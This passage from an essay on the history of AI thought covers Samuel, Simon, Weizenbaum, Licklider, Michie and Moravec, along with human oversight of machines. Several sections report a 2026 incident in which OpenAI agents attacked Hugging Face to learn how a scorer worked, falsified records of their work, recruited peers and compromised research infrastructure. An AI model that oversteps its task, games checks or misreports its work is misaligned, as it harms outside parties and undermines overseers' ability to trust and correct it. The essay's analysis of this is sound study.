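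Up to a point, this is a chain of subgoals like those in GPS. People set the agents an exercise. To pass it, the agents had to satisfy the scorer, which seemed to require knowing how it worked, and another company's computers seemed a good place to find out. Each aim served the one before it, but nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to look there. A servant's aims are supposed to come from its instructions and stay within them, but these agents went beyond their instructions while trying to carry them out.

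Other behavior is harder to trace back to the exercise. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part. Wijk and colleagues attributed the agents' readiness to join the attack partly to a belief that the group's research would be useful and partly to a general inclination to help their peers. An agent that gives up its own score for the group is not directly serving the goal it was set. Training may have produced this inclination, but the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. So it remains unclear whether the agents were pursuing derived aims in Samuel's sense at all.

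The findings are based largely on the agents' messages and written reasoning. There was so much of both that the three investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Wiener described the same difficulty. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July hundreds of agents were working on the attack. The investigators then needed six days at OpenAI, spread over late July and August, and much help from machines to work out what had happened.

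A defender of Samuel could call the whole affair one more of man's failings. People wrote the exercises, failed to notice that some were impossible, and connected the agents to shared equipment that did not keep them apart. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents hated people or wished to rule them. Many were interested in falsifying the records of their own work, but in the cases the investigators saw, their stated reason was to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

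The defender could also point to the exception of 1964. The models behind these agents are neural networks, and training sets the strengths of their connections, so they are closer to the Perceptron than to a checkers program whose terms Samuel had chosen himself. Nobody wrote down the rules by which the agents got from passing a test to breaking into a company. "Rules specified by the programmer" therefore does not describe them, and Samuel's argument was never about machines of this kind. This defense keeps Samuel consistent, but it limits his reassurance to machines whose makers can read the rules they reason by, which excludes the kind that people went on to build.

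A more hopeful defense is that a superhuman machine would understand what its makers wanted better than these agents did. The agents were not superhuman across most intellectual work, and some of their mistakes came from ignorance. But their reasoning shows that they recognized the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, so misread instructions were not the cause. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than nine in ten soon joined in.

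## How did Herbert Simon reconcile thinking machines with human dignity?

Samuel argued that people would stay in charge because machines had no wills. Simon could not argue that way, because he thought people were as determinate as computers. He also expected computers to become able to do any work a person could, but he gave two reasons for calm. The economic reason was that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. The moral reason was that people had lost their special place in the universe several times before and had always found a new basis for their dignity. Both appear in his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which he reprinted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965). They need separate treatment because the respect a person receives need not depend on having a secure job.

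### The jobs people would keep

Simon wrote the essay as a forecast for 1985 and took stock of what machines had already taken over. In a passage that Langlois quotes, he noted that people no longer supplied a significant part of the economy's power, and that machines had displaced them from many simple, repetitive tasks linking eye, brain and hand. People kept their greatest advantage, he wrote, in using the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in having legs that could carry all this over rough ground. The legs matter because even if a computer works out why a roof leaks, somebody still has to climb up and mend it.

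Simon was asking who should do a job, which is different from who can do it. The 1959 RAND paper *What have computers to do with management?* similarly argued that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences.

Suppose a person can make 2 designs or 10 deliveries in a day, while a machine can make 100 of either. A business with one person and one machine needs 60 designs today and as many deliveries as it can manage.

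| How they divide the work | Designs | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| The person designs; the machine makes the other 58 designs and then delivers | 60 | 42 |
| The person delivers; the machine makes all 60 designs and then delivers | 60 | 50 |

The business gets eight more deliveries if the person delivers. In the time each takes to produce a design, the person could make five deliveries but the machine could make only one, so the person's time is better spent delivering. This stays true however good the machine becomes, as long as its lead in design remains larger than its lead in deliveries and there is more work than it can do alone.

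### What those jobs would pay

Comparative advantage determines which job the person should do, but not what the job pays. The person's ten deliveries would take the machine a tenth of a day, so an employer who can rent another machine will pay the person no more than a tenth of its daily rent. If the rent falls from $1,000 to $50, the person's maximum daily pay falls from $100 to $5, even though their comparative advantage is the same.

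If competition brings prices down to the machine's costs, a delivery now costs 50 cents, so a day's pay of $5 still buys ten. It also buys ten designs, when the person could have made only two. But the worker can buy less of anything that machines do not make cheaper, such as land. If a room costs $20 a day throughout, the worker could pay for it five times over at the first wage and cannot afford it at the second.

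Draft horses were in this position in the twentieth century. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling carts, since they had no other trade, but most owners gave them up once trucks and tractors could do the hauling for less than a horse's upkeep. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines and vote for taxes on those who do. These protections come from property and politics, not from comparative advantage.

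Pascual Restrepo, an economist, reached a similar result for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumed that computers could do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing power kept growing. People might still do some of the work that growth does not depend on, but wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of national income would shrink towards zero. Most income would go to the owners of the computers. This need not mean general poverty, because a small share of a very large total may still be a decent income.

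### The quarrel with Heilbroner

Simon expected people to grow steadily richer. In *The Shape of Automation* he forecast that average family income would reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after the turn of the century. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed the book in March 1966, was already worried about jobs. Daniel Akst recounts in *Automation Anxiety* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2013) that Heilbroner warned that machines now threatened office skills such as filing, checking and calculating. In the review, which Akst quotes, Heilbroner saw a separate problem in the growth Simon predicted. At Simon's rate, he calculated, average family income would reach $112,000 in 2045 and $224,000 a century after the review. He thought that unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium", demand would reach a ceiling by then or much sooner.

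Simon answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that May. He said he had great respect for people's ability, given a little warning, to find reasonable ways of spending $112,000 "without vomiting". He wondered whether Heilbroner was really worried about the common man, and teased him with the idea that leisure means self-improvement for oneself and drunkenness for everybody else. He noted that unemployment was below 4 percent and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

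Akst thinks Simon was right about people's ability to spend, though wrong about the particular numbers. Those numbers were averages, however, which don't show who gets the money. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, Simon mocked critics who foresaw a choice between eating to the vomiting point and the boredom of unwanted leisure, and remarked in passing that people without jobs would not be able to buy the food. He meant to show that the critics' picture was muddled. But an economy can have a very high average income while many people can't afford much, if the income goes mainly to those who own the machines.

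The history was good evidence about the machines of the previous half century. Most of those machines needed operators, and a better machine usually made an hour of its operator's work more valuable. A machine that could do any human job would not need an operator, so Simon's claim about technology removed one of the conditions that had made his economic evidence reassuring. Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. Gray (1970), reviewing the book for a student newspaper, the Michigan Daily, found it remarkable that Simon expected computers to do anything a man can do while the economic structure stayed much the same.

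Langlois offers a better defense than Simon's own. He argues that whatever else engineers could build, it will still make economic sense to build "idiots-savants", machines that are each very good at one well-defined task. Growing markets will then push people into the work evolution equipped them for, from walking about to exercising judgment in surprising situations. If he is right, machines like the one in the example, which is equally good at everything, will be rare. But he wrote in 2002, and companies have since found it profitable to build AI models that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. His argument still has some force for work that needs hands and legs.

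### Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

At the end of the 1960 essay, Simon turned from jobs to self-respect. He thought people had always built their ethics around some account of what makes them unique. Copernicus had removed them from the center of the universe, Darwin had denied them a separate creation, and Freud had cast doubt on whether reason governed what they did. Now machines that think and learn were taking away their claim to be the only species that could deal intelligently with a complicated world. Simon was confident that people would again find an account of their place that met their need for dignity and purpose, but he expected it to differ from the current one as much as Copernicus's astronomy had differed from Ptolemy's.

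Freud had drawn up this list of blows to human pride himself, with his own work third. In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1967), an article in the journal *Technology and Culture*, the historian Bruce Mazlish extended the list much as Simon did. Mazlish thought each of the three thinkers had closed a gap that people had imagined between themselves and the rest of nature. A fourth gap remained, between people and their machines, and he attributed much of people's distrust of technology to their reluctance to give up this distinction. Simon wrote that people were losing the distinction and would have to replace it, whereas Mazlish thought they would get on better with machines once they stopped insisting on it.

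The precedents of Copernicus and Darwin support less than Simon wanted. Their theories changed what people believed about themselves but did not create anything that competed with people for work. A superhuman machine would be something new, able to do people's work and perhaps to make decisions about them. The precedents give some reason to think that human self-esteem can recover from unwelcome news, but they provide no evidence about how people fare beside something more capable than they are.

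Simon returned to the subject in *What Computers Mean for Man and Society*, a 1977 article in *Science*. He observed that the most heated attacks on the computer had shifted from jobs and privacy to the claim that it led people to see themselves as machines. He saw the dispute over thinking machines as largely a confrontation between an ethic that bases human worth on people's separateness from the rest of nature and one that treats people as part of nature and subject to its laws. In his view, artificial intelligence challenged only the first ethic.

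This is a stronger argument than the one from precedent, because it gives a reason why intelligence might not matter to dignity. Few people believe that a slow reader has less worth than a quick one, or that a chess champion's pain counts for more than a beginner's. If people matter because they can suffer, love somebody, or have plans for their lives, then a cleverer machine does not reduce their dignity. But Simon's distinction does not establish this by itself. Rocks are part of nature too, so a naturalist still has to say which natural features give a creature dignity.

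### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that Simon's new description of people itself injured their dignity. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate part of a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed by how seriously other people took it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers should never perform certain tasks, even if they can.

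Weizenbaum took one of his main examples from Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Simon had written that an ant's path over rough ground looks complicated mostly because the ground is, and that the ant "viewed as a behaving system" is quite simple. Simon then proposed to explore the same hypothesis about people (quoted from Weizenbaum's book in a review in *Science in Christian Perspective*). Weizenbaum (1975) called the passage one of the most explicit statements of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account.

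The first half of the charge is hard to sustain, since all science simplifies. Simon had also said what he was leaving out. In the same passage he conceded that an ant is complex at the level of cells or molecules, and his theory of motivation had openly set aside subjective feelings. The second half is more serious, because someone who starts by ignoring feelings for the purposes of a theory may end up ignoring them in how patients or employees are treated.

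Weizenbaum explained this danger most clearly in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), which replied to a draft review by McCarthy. He maintained that an individual is dehumanized whenever others treat him as "less than a whole person". His example was a surgeon, who could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient. That distance is legitimate during surgery, but he thought many surgeons come to see their patients as nothing more than objects to cut and sew, and eventually see everyone that way, including themselves. He believed patients must never be put in a situation that encourages them to do the same, and he feared that psychotherapy by computer would necessarily have this effect.

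Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, tried to reduce the 280-page book to an argument that readers could check. According to Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, it runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
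3. Therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs that call for understanding and empathy.

Buchanan doubted that anyone could apply the first premise as it stood, because people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, for example when they vote. The argument also needs a further premise, that dealing with people without fully understanding them amounts to treating them as less than whole. By that standard, most human officials and nearly every emergency room doctor treat people as less than whole. Weizenbaum could answer with his example of the surgeon, who may understand very little about the patient's life during an operation but can still remember, at some level, that there is a person on the table. On this reading, the test is whether anyone involved regards the patient as a person, and the question for a computer therapist is whether a machine can do that.

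Weizenbaum saw no way to set an upper bound on the intelligence a computer could reach in principle. He argued only that its intelligence would remain "alien" to some human concerns, because a computer would not grow up among people as a child does. So he and Simon agreed, though neither emphasized it, that human dignity can't depend on people being the most intelligent things around. They disagreed about whether a scientific description of people could threaten that dignity.

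### McCarthy's defense

McCarthy called his published review *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). Weizenbaum had replied to a draft of it, and two days later McCarthy answered him point by point in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He denied that computers must remain alien. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind miss much of ordinary experience, yet those who overcome their handicaps develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's.

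This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding people requires the usual senses, but it is a weaker reply to Weizenbaum. A deaf and blind child still has a human body, gets hungry and tired, and learns from relatives who hold its hands. None of this was true of a computer in 1976, so the example doesn't show how much of a human upbringing can be missing before understanding fails.

McCarthy's argument about therapy was stronger. Weizenbaum had compared computer therapy with prefrontal lobotomy, brain surgery that "cured" some mental disorders but did terrible harm. McCarthy, defending the word "cure", preferred to say that lobotomy did not cure people at all, because it destroyed essential parts of their personalities. This correction brings his position closer to Weizenbaum's. If destroying a personality disqualifies a treatment, then leaving patients convinced that they are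 mere objects might disqualify one too. A trial could investigate whether a computer therapist would do this to patients. McCarthy suggested debating whether such a program would be immoral if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects. He thought that work on one was premature, because too little was known about how the mind works.

He also defended the scientific outlook. He wrote that when the Defense Department or anyone else puts wrong assumptions into a computer and gets wrong answers, it is a mistake to blame rationality rather than the assumptions. He called science the main reliable source of general knowledge, including knowledge of human behavior, but admitted that it was slow and that in some areas its present theories might be worse than unguided common sense. He added that he wasn't satisfied with this formulation. His admission about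 present theories matters because an administrator who relies on a bad theory of people can harm them long before science corrects it.

### Who would choose the aims?

McCarthy said he could give only trivial answers to the question "who and what am I?" He found it more fruitful to ask "what should I do", "what may I do" and "what do I want to do". These questions suggest a basis for dignity that fits Simon's naturalism fairly well. People could accept that machines reason better than they do and still value themselves as the ones who decide the purpose of that reasoning.

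Simon seems to have assumed that people would keep the role of setting purposes. He described the loss of uniqueness as a blow to how people saw themselves, and thought the remedy was a better account of their place in nature. In the 1966 letter he complained that concern about automation used up "worrying capacity" that people should save for real problems, which he listed as population, poverty, the bomb and human neuroses. In 1977 he argued that new knowledge gives people the power to produce new outcomes, and that whether these are good or bad depends on the purposes they serve.

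He had some reason for this confidence, because one can't measure a machine's choice of aims against a person's the way one can compare their work in design or delivery. A machine might predict better than I can which dinner I will enjoy, but my enjoyment still settles whether the prediction was right. In a company or a government, though, somebody has to turn what many people want into instructions, and that takes judgment, which a superhuman machine would presumably have in abundance.

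Weizenbaum thought people were already giving up this role. In Buchanan's summary, he argued that programs had become so complex that nobody understood the basis for their decisions, and that managers and physicians no longer felt responsible for the results. Buchanan accepted that some managers had surrendered responsibility to technology. He wanted competent managers who understood why a program reached its decision and remained able and willing to overrule it, helped by programs that could display their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. This was a sensible standard for the programs of 1976, because a well-informed manager could hope to catch their mistakes. But if a program is right more often than the manager, each overruling is more likely to do harm than good, and a conscientious manager will overrule it less and less, while still formally approving the company's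 aims.

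## What kind of partnership did researchers expect, and how long was it to last?

Buchanan wanted managers who could question and overrule a program's decision, but Licklider wanted people involved much earlier, while they were still working out what to ask. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" he proposed that a person and a computer should think a problem through together, each doing the part it did better. He conceded that machines would eventually do most of the thinking by themselves, and his estimates of how long the partnership would be useful ranged from 10 to 500 years.

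### What each partner would do

Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider contrasted this with two arrangements that engineers had already built, neither of which he counted as a partnership. In the older one, a machine extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the direction. In the newer one, engineers had tried to automate a whole system but only partly succeeded, so people stayed on mainly to do the jobs the engineers had been unable to automate.

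His evidence that people needed a partner came from watching himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that he was mostly keeping records, and had to settle for less detail. He still found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For instance, he once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

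If Licklider spent 85 percent of an eight-hour day on preparation, he had 72 minutes left for everything else. Had a computer taken over all the preparation, he could have done nearly seven times as much of the rest, assuming he could keep it up. He knew that he had observed only himself, and he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. He also admitted that his choice of work had depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether he could manage the clerical side.

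In the partnership J. C. R. Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, think of hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with rare events for which the program had no routine. He pointed out that such events, taken together, were often too common to neglect. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model and test it against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look things up. It could also make simple evaluations of proposed actions and do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though in those last two areas it would have "a clearly secondary status".

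All this had to happen at the speed of conversation. Licklider asked his readers to imagine directing a battle with a computer in 1960, when someone with a problem might spend a day with a programmer and then wait until the following week for 47 seconds of calculation.

### Ten years or 500

The time limit came from an Air Force study group on future research, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left twenty years, which Licklider divided into five for developing the partnership and fifteen for using it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", so the partnership, counted from 1965, could end as early as 1975 or as late as 2465. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but he only had to persuade readers that the partnership would last long enough to be worth the effort of building it. He expected those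 years to be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

Licklider's concession fits awkwardly with his metaphor of the fig and the insect, which stay together because each needs the other. Once machines could form the hypotheses and judge the results, they would no longer need human thinking, though people would still need them. Licklider did not discuss what would then keep the two together. He wrote that people would supply the goals "of course, at least in the early years", but did not say who would supply them afterwards.

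### Amplifiers with no end date

Other researchers who wanted machines to strengthen human thinking set no date for handing it over. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956, in a volume that McCarthy co-edited. Ashby treated problem solving as selecting a right answer from many possibilities. He argued that a machine could amplify a person's power to select, much as a crane amplifies its operator's strength. A head teacher, for example, may recognize a workable timetable at once but be unable to find one. With an amplifier, the teacher would specify what counts as workable and the machine would search the possibilities. The person contributes only the standard, but the machine has no basis for selecting without it, as Samuel found with the piece term in checkers.

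Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave people much more to do. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated a person's language, methods and training as parts of one system with the computer, and he wanted to improve all of them together. He gave the example of a writing machine that would let an author rearrange a draft easily. The author would save some typing, but would also begin to compose differently, trying out an order of argument that had been too much trouble before. Warren Brodey and Nilo Lindgren quoted Engelbart's name for this, the "reverberation principle", in *Human Enhancement*. An improvement at one level opens up possibilities at higher levels, and these create a need for further improvements lower down.

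Engelbart measured success by what the person could now do. A machine that solved the problem while its owner watched would have augmented nobody, however good the solution. His programme therefore contained a reason to keep people involved even if machines became better at thinking than they were, but it gave no reason why an employer who only wanted the solution should care.

Brodey and Lindgren wrote their piece as a sequel to a 1967 article that had called for machines that respond intelligently to individual users. They described a controller, already used experimentally for aircraft, that tried small random changes and kept those that improved performance. R. L. Barron, one of its developers, expected later versions to adapt to the user's needs and desires. He wanted the controller to infer how things were going from the user's automatic reactions, so that the user would not have to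 explain those needs and desires in words.

This changes the partnership, because Licklider's human partner chooses a criterion and can say what it is, whereas Barron's controller would infer one. If a driver's grip tightens, the car might reasonably slow down, but the driver may be gripping the wheel because a truck is too close behind. Brodey and Lindgren thought it important that a controller's measure of performance give "an unequivocal indication" of whether things were getting better, which people's reflexes rarely provide.

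### The ending that masters could not win

Michie worried about the reverse, that people might not understand the machine. His favorite evidence came from a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories, which played the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and with perfect play it needs at most 31 moves to take the rook or give checkmate. Chess masters thought they could win this ending against anybody.

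Thompson had worked out the best move in every possible position and stored the results in a table. McCarthy's *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980) describes one version of the method for building such a table, which works backwards from won positions. The first pass marks every position in which the queen's side has already won. Each later pass marks any remaining position from which that side can force its way into a marked position within a move by each player, until a pass finds nothing new. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in about 16.8 million ways, and symmetry cuts this to about two million. Michie gave the size of Thompson's table as four million entries, which would agree with McCarthy's figure if the table listed each arrangement twice, once for each side to move.

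At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to win with the queen while the program defended with the rook. They tried many times and failed, though every position they faced was winning. According to Michie and Johnston's *The Creative Computer* (1984), the program's play confused them because players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this ending, since the king protects the rook. The program repeatedly separated them whenever the table showed that this would delay defeat longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but the program could not explain its moves, and Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table.

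The grandmaster Walter Browne took up the same challenge in 1978, against Thompson's chess machine, Belle. A chess player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. There were no pawns, so Browne had fifty moves to win the rook or give checkmate. DavidMMIX writes in *Browne v Belle*, a set of notes on the two games, that Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves of the first. The chess columnist Mark Rubery reports in *Mark Rubery Chess* that Browne prepared for a rematch and won it, taking the rook on move 50. That was the last move he had, and perfect play would have required at least 19 fewer.

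*How God plays chess*, a ChessBase recollection by someone who watched strong players call the ending "quite easy" and then fail at it, dates these events to the early 1980s. But Chessprogramming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases* lists an article on the match from the January 1979 issue of the *Minnesota Chess Journal*, so the earlier date must be right.

Browne's second game is some evidence against Michie, because it showed that a strong player with time to prepare could learn to beat a machine that explained nothing. But Browne had to find the ideas for himself, the ending had only four pieces, and his failure in the first game did no harm beyond hurting his pride a little.

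### The human window

Michie's remedy was to require that machines hold their knowledge in a form people could use. A program can play Thompson's ending in several ways, which need different amounts of memory and calculation. Van Emden and Vellino explain in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that Michie distinguished between a method a person could carry out and one a person could understand.

| How the program chooses a move | Could a person carry it out? | Could a person understand it? |
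|---|---|---|
| Looks up the position in a complete table | Yes, like using a telephone directory | No, the table gives no reasons |
| Searches every line of play to the end | No, there are far too many | In principle, since it uses only the rules of chess |
| Matches the position to a rule with an aim, such as driving the enemy king to the edge | Yes | Yes |

The "human window" is the range where both answers are yes. A table falls outside it because it gives a supervisor too little information, and a search because it gives too much. A search program can print its whole analysis, but Michie and Johnston pointed out that this might run to a hundred million positions. They compared it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed the operators and led them to make more mistakes.

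The requirement extended to programs that learn. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) adds intelligibility to the user to the usual aims of machine learning, which are to make stored information more accurate, more plentiful or more efficient to use.

A steelworks provided better evidence than chess that this mattered. In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens put a computer in control of a mill that rolled hot slabs of steel into thin sheet. The results were disappointing, so the company kept the human operators as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a fault. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators were tempted to step in when it was running well, learned to leave it alone, and then failed to step in when they should have. The company had given them the authority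 to intervene but no way to know when to use it, which was Wiener's complaint about the off switch.

Michie and Johnston thought an "ultra-clever" machine would become dangerous sooner than the ultraintelligent machine that Good and Fredkin had speculated about. An ultra-clever machine only has to do one important job, such as directing air traffic, in a way that the people responsible can't follow. It doesn't have to be able to redesign itself or surpass people at everything. Michie and Johnston wanted designers to give up some performance to keep machines understandable, and argued that society could afford this because machines kept getting cheaper while human labor did not.

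That argument is good when the drawback is a slower or more expensive computer. It's weaker when a rival doesn't accept the same limit. An air force that uses only tactics its officers can follow may lose to one that doesn't, and a bank may fear losing to its competitors in the same way. Van Emden and Vellino found that efficiency could favor the window, since on a small enough computer a program that used chess ideas would need fewer computing resources than a full table or a full search. But they acknowledged that even the cheapest computers on sale could by then hold the table for this ending.

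Some tasks may also have no window. Michie treated whether a given task had one as a research question. A superhuman machine would presumably find methods that have no short description in human terms, as happened in a chess ending with four pieces. Its makers could still have it produce an explanation that people found convincing. But the explanation might not give the real reason for the decision, and a supervisor who could check that would hardly need the explanation.

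### Staying in charge as the weaker partner

Human business partners usually want somewhat different things, so they protect themselves with contracts and the option to leave. Licklider included no such protections because he assumed, as Samuel did, that his computer would have no aims except those people gave it, and so nothing to gain. But unlike Samuel's servant, Licklider's computer was supposed to help people decide what to ask, which gives it some influence over those aims.

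When he studied his own work, he found that what he could plot and calculate had steered what he chose to investigate. A computer that speeds up one line of research but not another will also steer its user, even if nobody intends it. If the computer also proposes the hypotheses and estimates which will succeed, the user may set every goal but seldom set one that the computer did not suggest.

Licklider also wanted people to leave more of the detail to computers. He observed that people gave computers a course to follow but gave each other a goal, and that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with the whole route written out. He expected computers to learn to find their own course to a stated goal, which would make them far more useful and leave the person to check the result instead of each step. This works well if a bad result is easy to recognize. A traveler can tell whether he has reached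 Los Angeles, but a general who has asked for a plan that will deter an enemy may not find out for years whether he got one.

Simon's comparative advantage could give a weaker partner something to do, but it offers no reason for that work to be supervision. Experiments suggest that supervision is a poor choice when the supervisor is the weaker of the two. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task, while adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and the results were more favorable when people were creating something. The experiments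 date from 2020 to 2023. Most used systems much less capable than today's, and many gave people little practice with them.

Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person overrules the machine in 20 cases chosen at random, the pair will be right in about 86, which is worse than the machine alone. If the person could pick out exactly the ten cases the machine gets wrong, the pair would be right in 97. The person is no more accurate in the second example, but knows when to step in. This is the strongest case for Michie's window, because a supervisor outside it can't reliably tell when the machine is wrong and may make the results worse by overruling it.

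AI companies now work in something close to Licklider's arrangement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for each workday of human labor. The company wrote that people "still set our research priorities", judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Fortune (2026) remarked that OpenAI had been careful to stress this.

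This division of labor is almost the same as the one in Licklider's paper, and the word "still" hints that it, too, may not be permanent. The company's figures lend it some support. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So the agents needed help with much of the longer work, though the figure doesn't distinguish between people correcting mistakes and people changing their minds about what they wanted.

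OpenAI also reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents did little of the planning, because a decision about what to study next may take one sentence and the code to study it ten thousand lines. Planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it. A count of text also can't measure how much the agents' analyses influenced the priorities people later set. OpenAI was assessing itself, and it called its measurements preliminary.

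People at OpenAI did use their power to stop. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, they temporarily shut down the service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. The shutdown worked, but it came nine days after hundreds of agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, because the company had not found out sooner that it was needed. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision, and acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

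## Why did some researchers welcome machines as humanity's successors?

Licklider expected machines to do most of the thinking eventually, but he did not discuss what would become of people then. Edward Fredkin, Hans Moravec and the astronomer Robert Jastrow did so in the late 1970s, and all three expected machines to take over humanity's leading role. Moravec and Jastrow thought people should be glad, because machines would carry on the growth of intelligence that had produced people. The idea that machines would succeed humanity was already more than a century old. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* recounts that Samuel Butler, whose predicted catastrophe Wiener had in mind, wrote in 1863 that people were "creating our own successors".

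### Intelligence without a body

Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway's *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) removed one obstacle to seeing a machine as an heir, the belief that it could not really have a mind. MacGowan was a computer scientist who had worked at Redstone Arsenal, the Army's rocket center in Alabama. According to *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, he described thinking as a set of information-processing functions and chose five criteria for recognizing it in any life-form. One was input, the ability to react to physical events around it. People do this with their eyes and ears, and a computer could do it with a camera.

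The essay *The Mind of the Machine* quotes MacGowan and Ordway's claim that a general-purpose digital computer "can think in every sense of the word", whatever definition of thinking one chooses. That goes too far, since somebody could define thinking as something only brains do. MacGowan and Ordway had really decided that only function counts, which leaves open what would happen to people once machines could think better than they did. The historian Steven Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, later named them among the writers who had raised the idea of a "postbiological universe", where culture rather than biology has produced the leading intelligence.

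### Fredkin's three events

Fredkin gave his views in an interview for McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*. The interview probably took place no later than 1977, since McCorduck (2019) recalls delivering the manuscript at Christmas that year.

Fredkin said that machines with independent goals would eventually appear whatever people did. There might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but he thought it would be very hard to keep something a million times smarter than oneself as a slave. He imagined two such machines, Sam and George, standing close together so that they could exchange information quickly. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the person has finished the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam can only answer, "Things in general." The machines do not harm the visitor, but they have no use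 for him either, and Fredkin expected people and machines to talk only when the machines condescended to.

Fredkin didn't think intelligent machines should make people feel diminished. *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001) quotes him recalling John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam hammer, and saying that intellectuals were now up against an intellectual steam hammer. It didn't make him feel bad that a crane lifts more than a person can. He considered three events equally important: the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence.

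The comparison with a crane is a good answer to wounded pride, like Simon's appeal to Copernicus. It's less comforting about machines with goals of their own, because a crane lifts what its operator wants it to.

### Moravec's heirs

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, expected the change much sooner than most of his colleagues did. He argued that AI had disappointed people mainly because its computers were about a million times too slow. He wrote the first version of the essay in 1976, and the science fiction magazine *Analog* published it in 1979.

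Moravec based one of his estimates on the eye. Near the retina, a thin layer of nerve cells performs a simple operation, such as detecting edges, on a picture of about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec reckoned that the visual part of the brain was a thousand times as thick as this layer, so he estimated that it performed 10,000 of these operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to do one. That made it 1.6 million times too slow, though he conceded that clever programming might reduce the gap to 100,000. He thought the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years, and that fifteen years later a machine with human abilities might cost as little as a pocket calculator.

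Moravec expected superhuman machines to be cheap, tireless and able to work on improving their own design. He wrote that people would "simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were made. His reasons were largely economic. In space, people need air, gravity and protection from radiation, while a machine can operate in the open on sunlight. Communities with more machines and fewer people would therefore expand faster, and their human members would increasingly become "a parasitic drag". In the long run, the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

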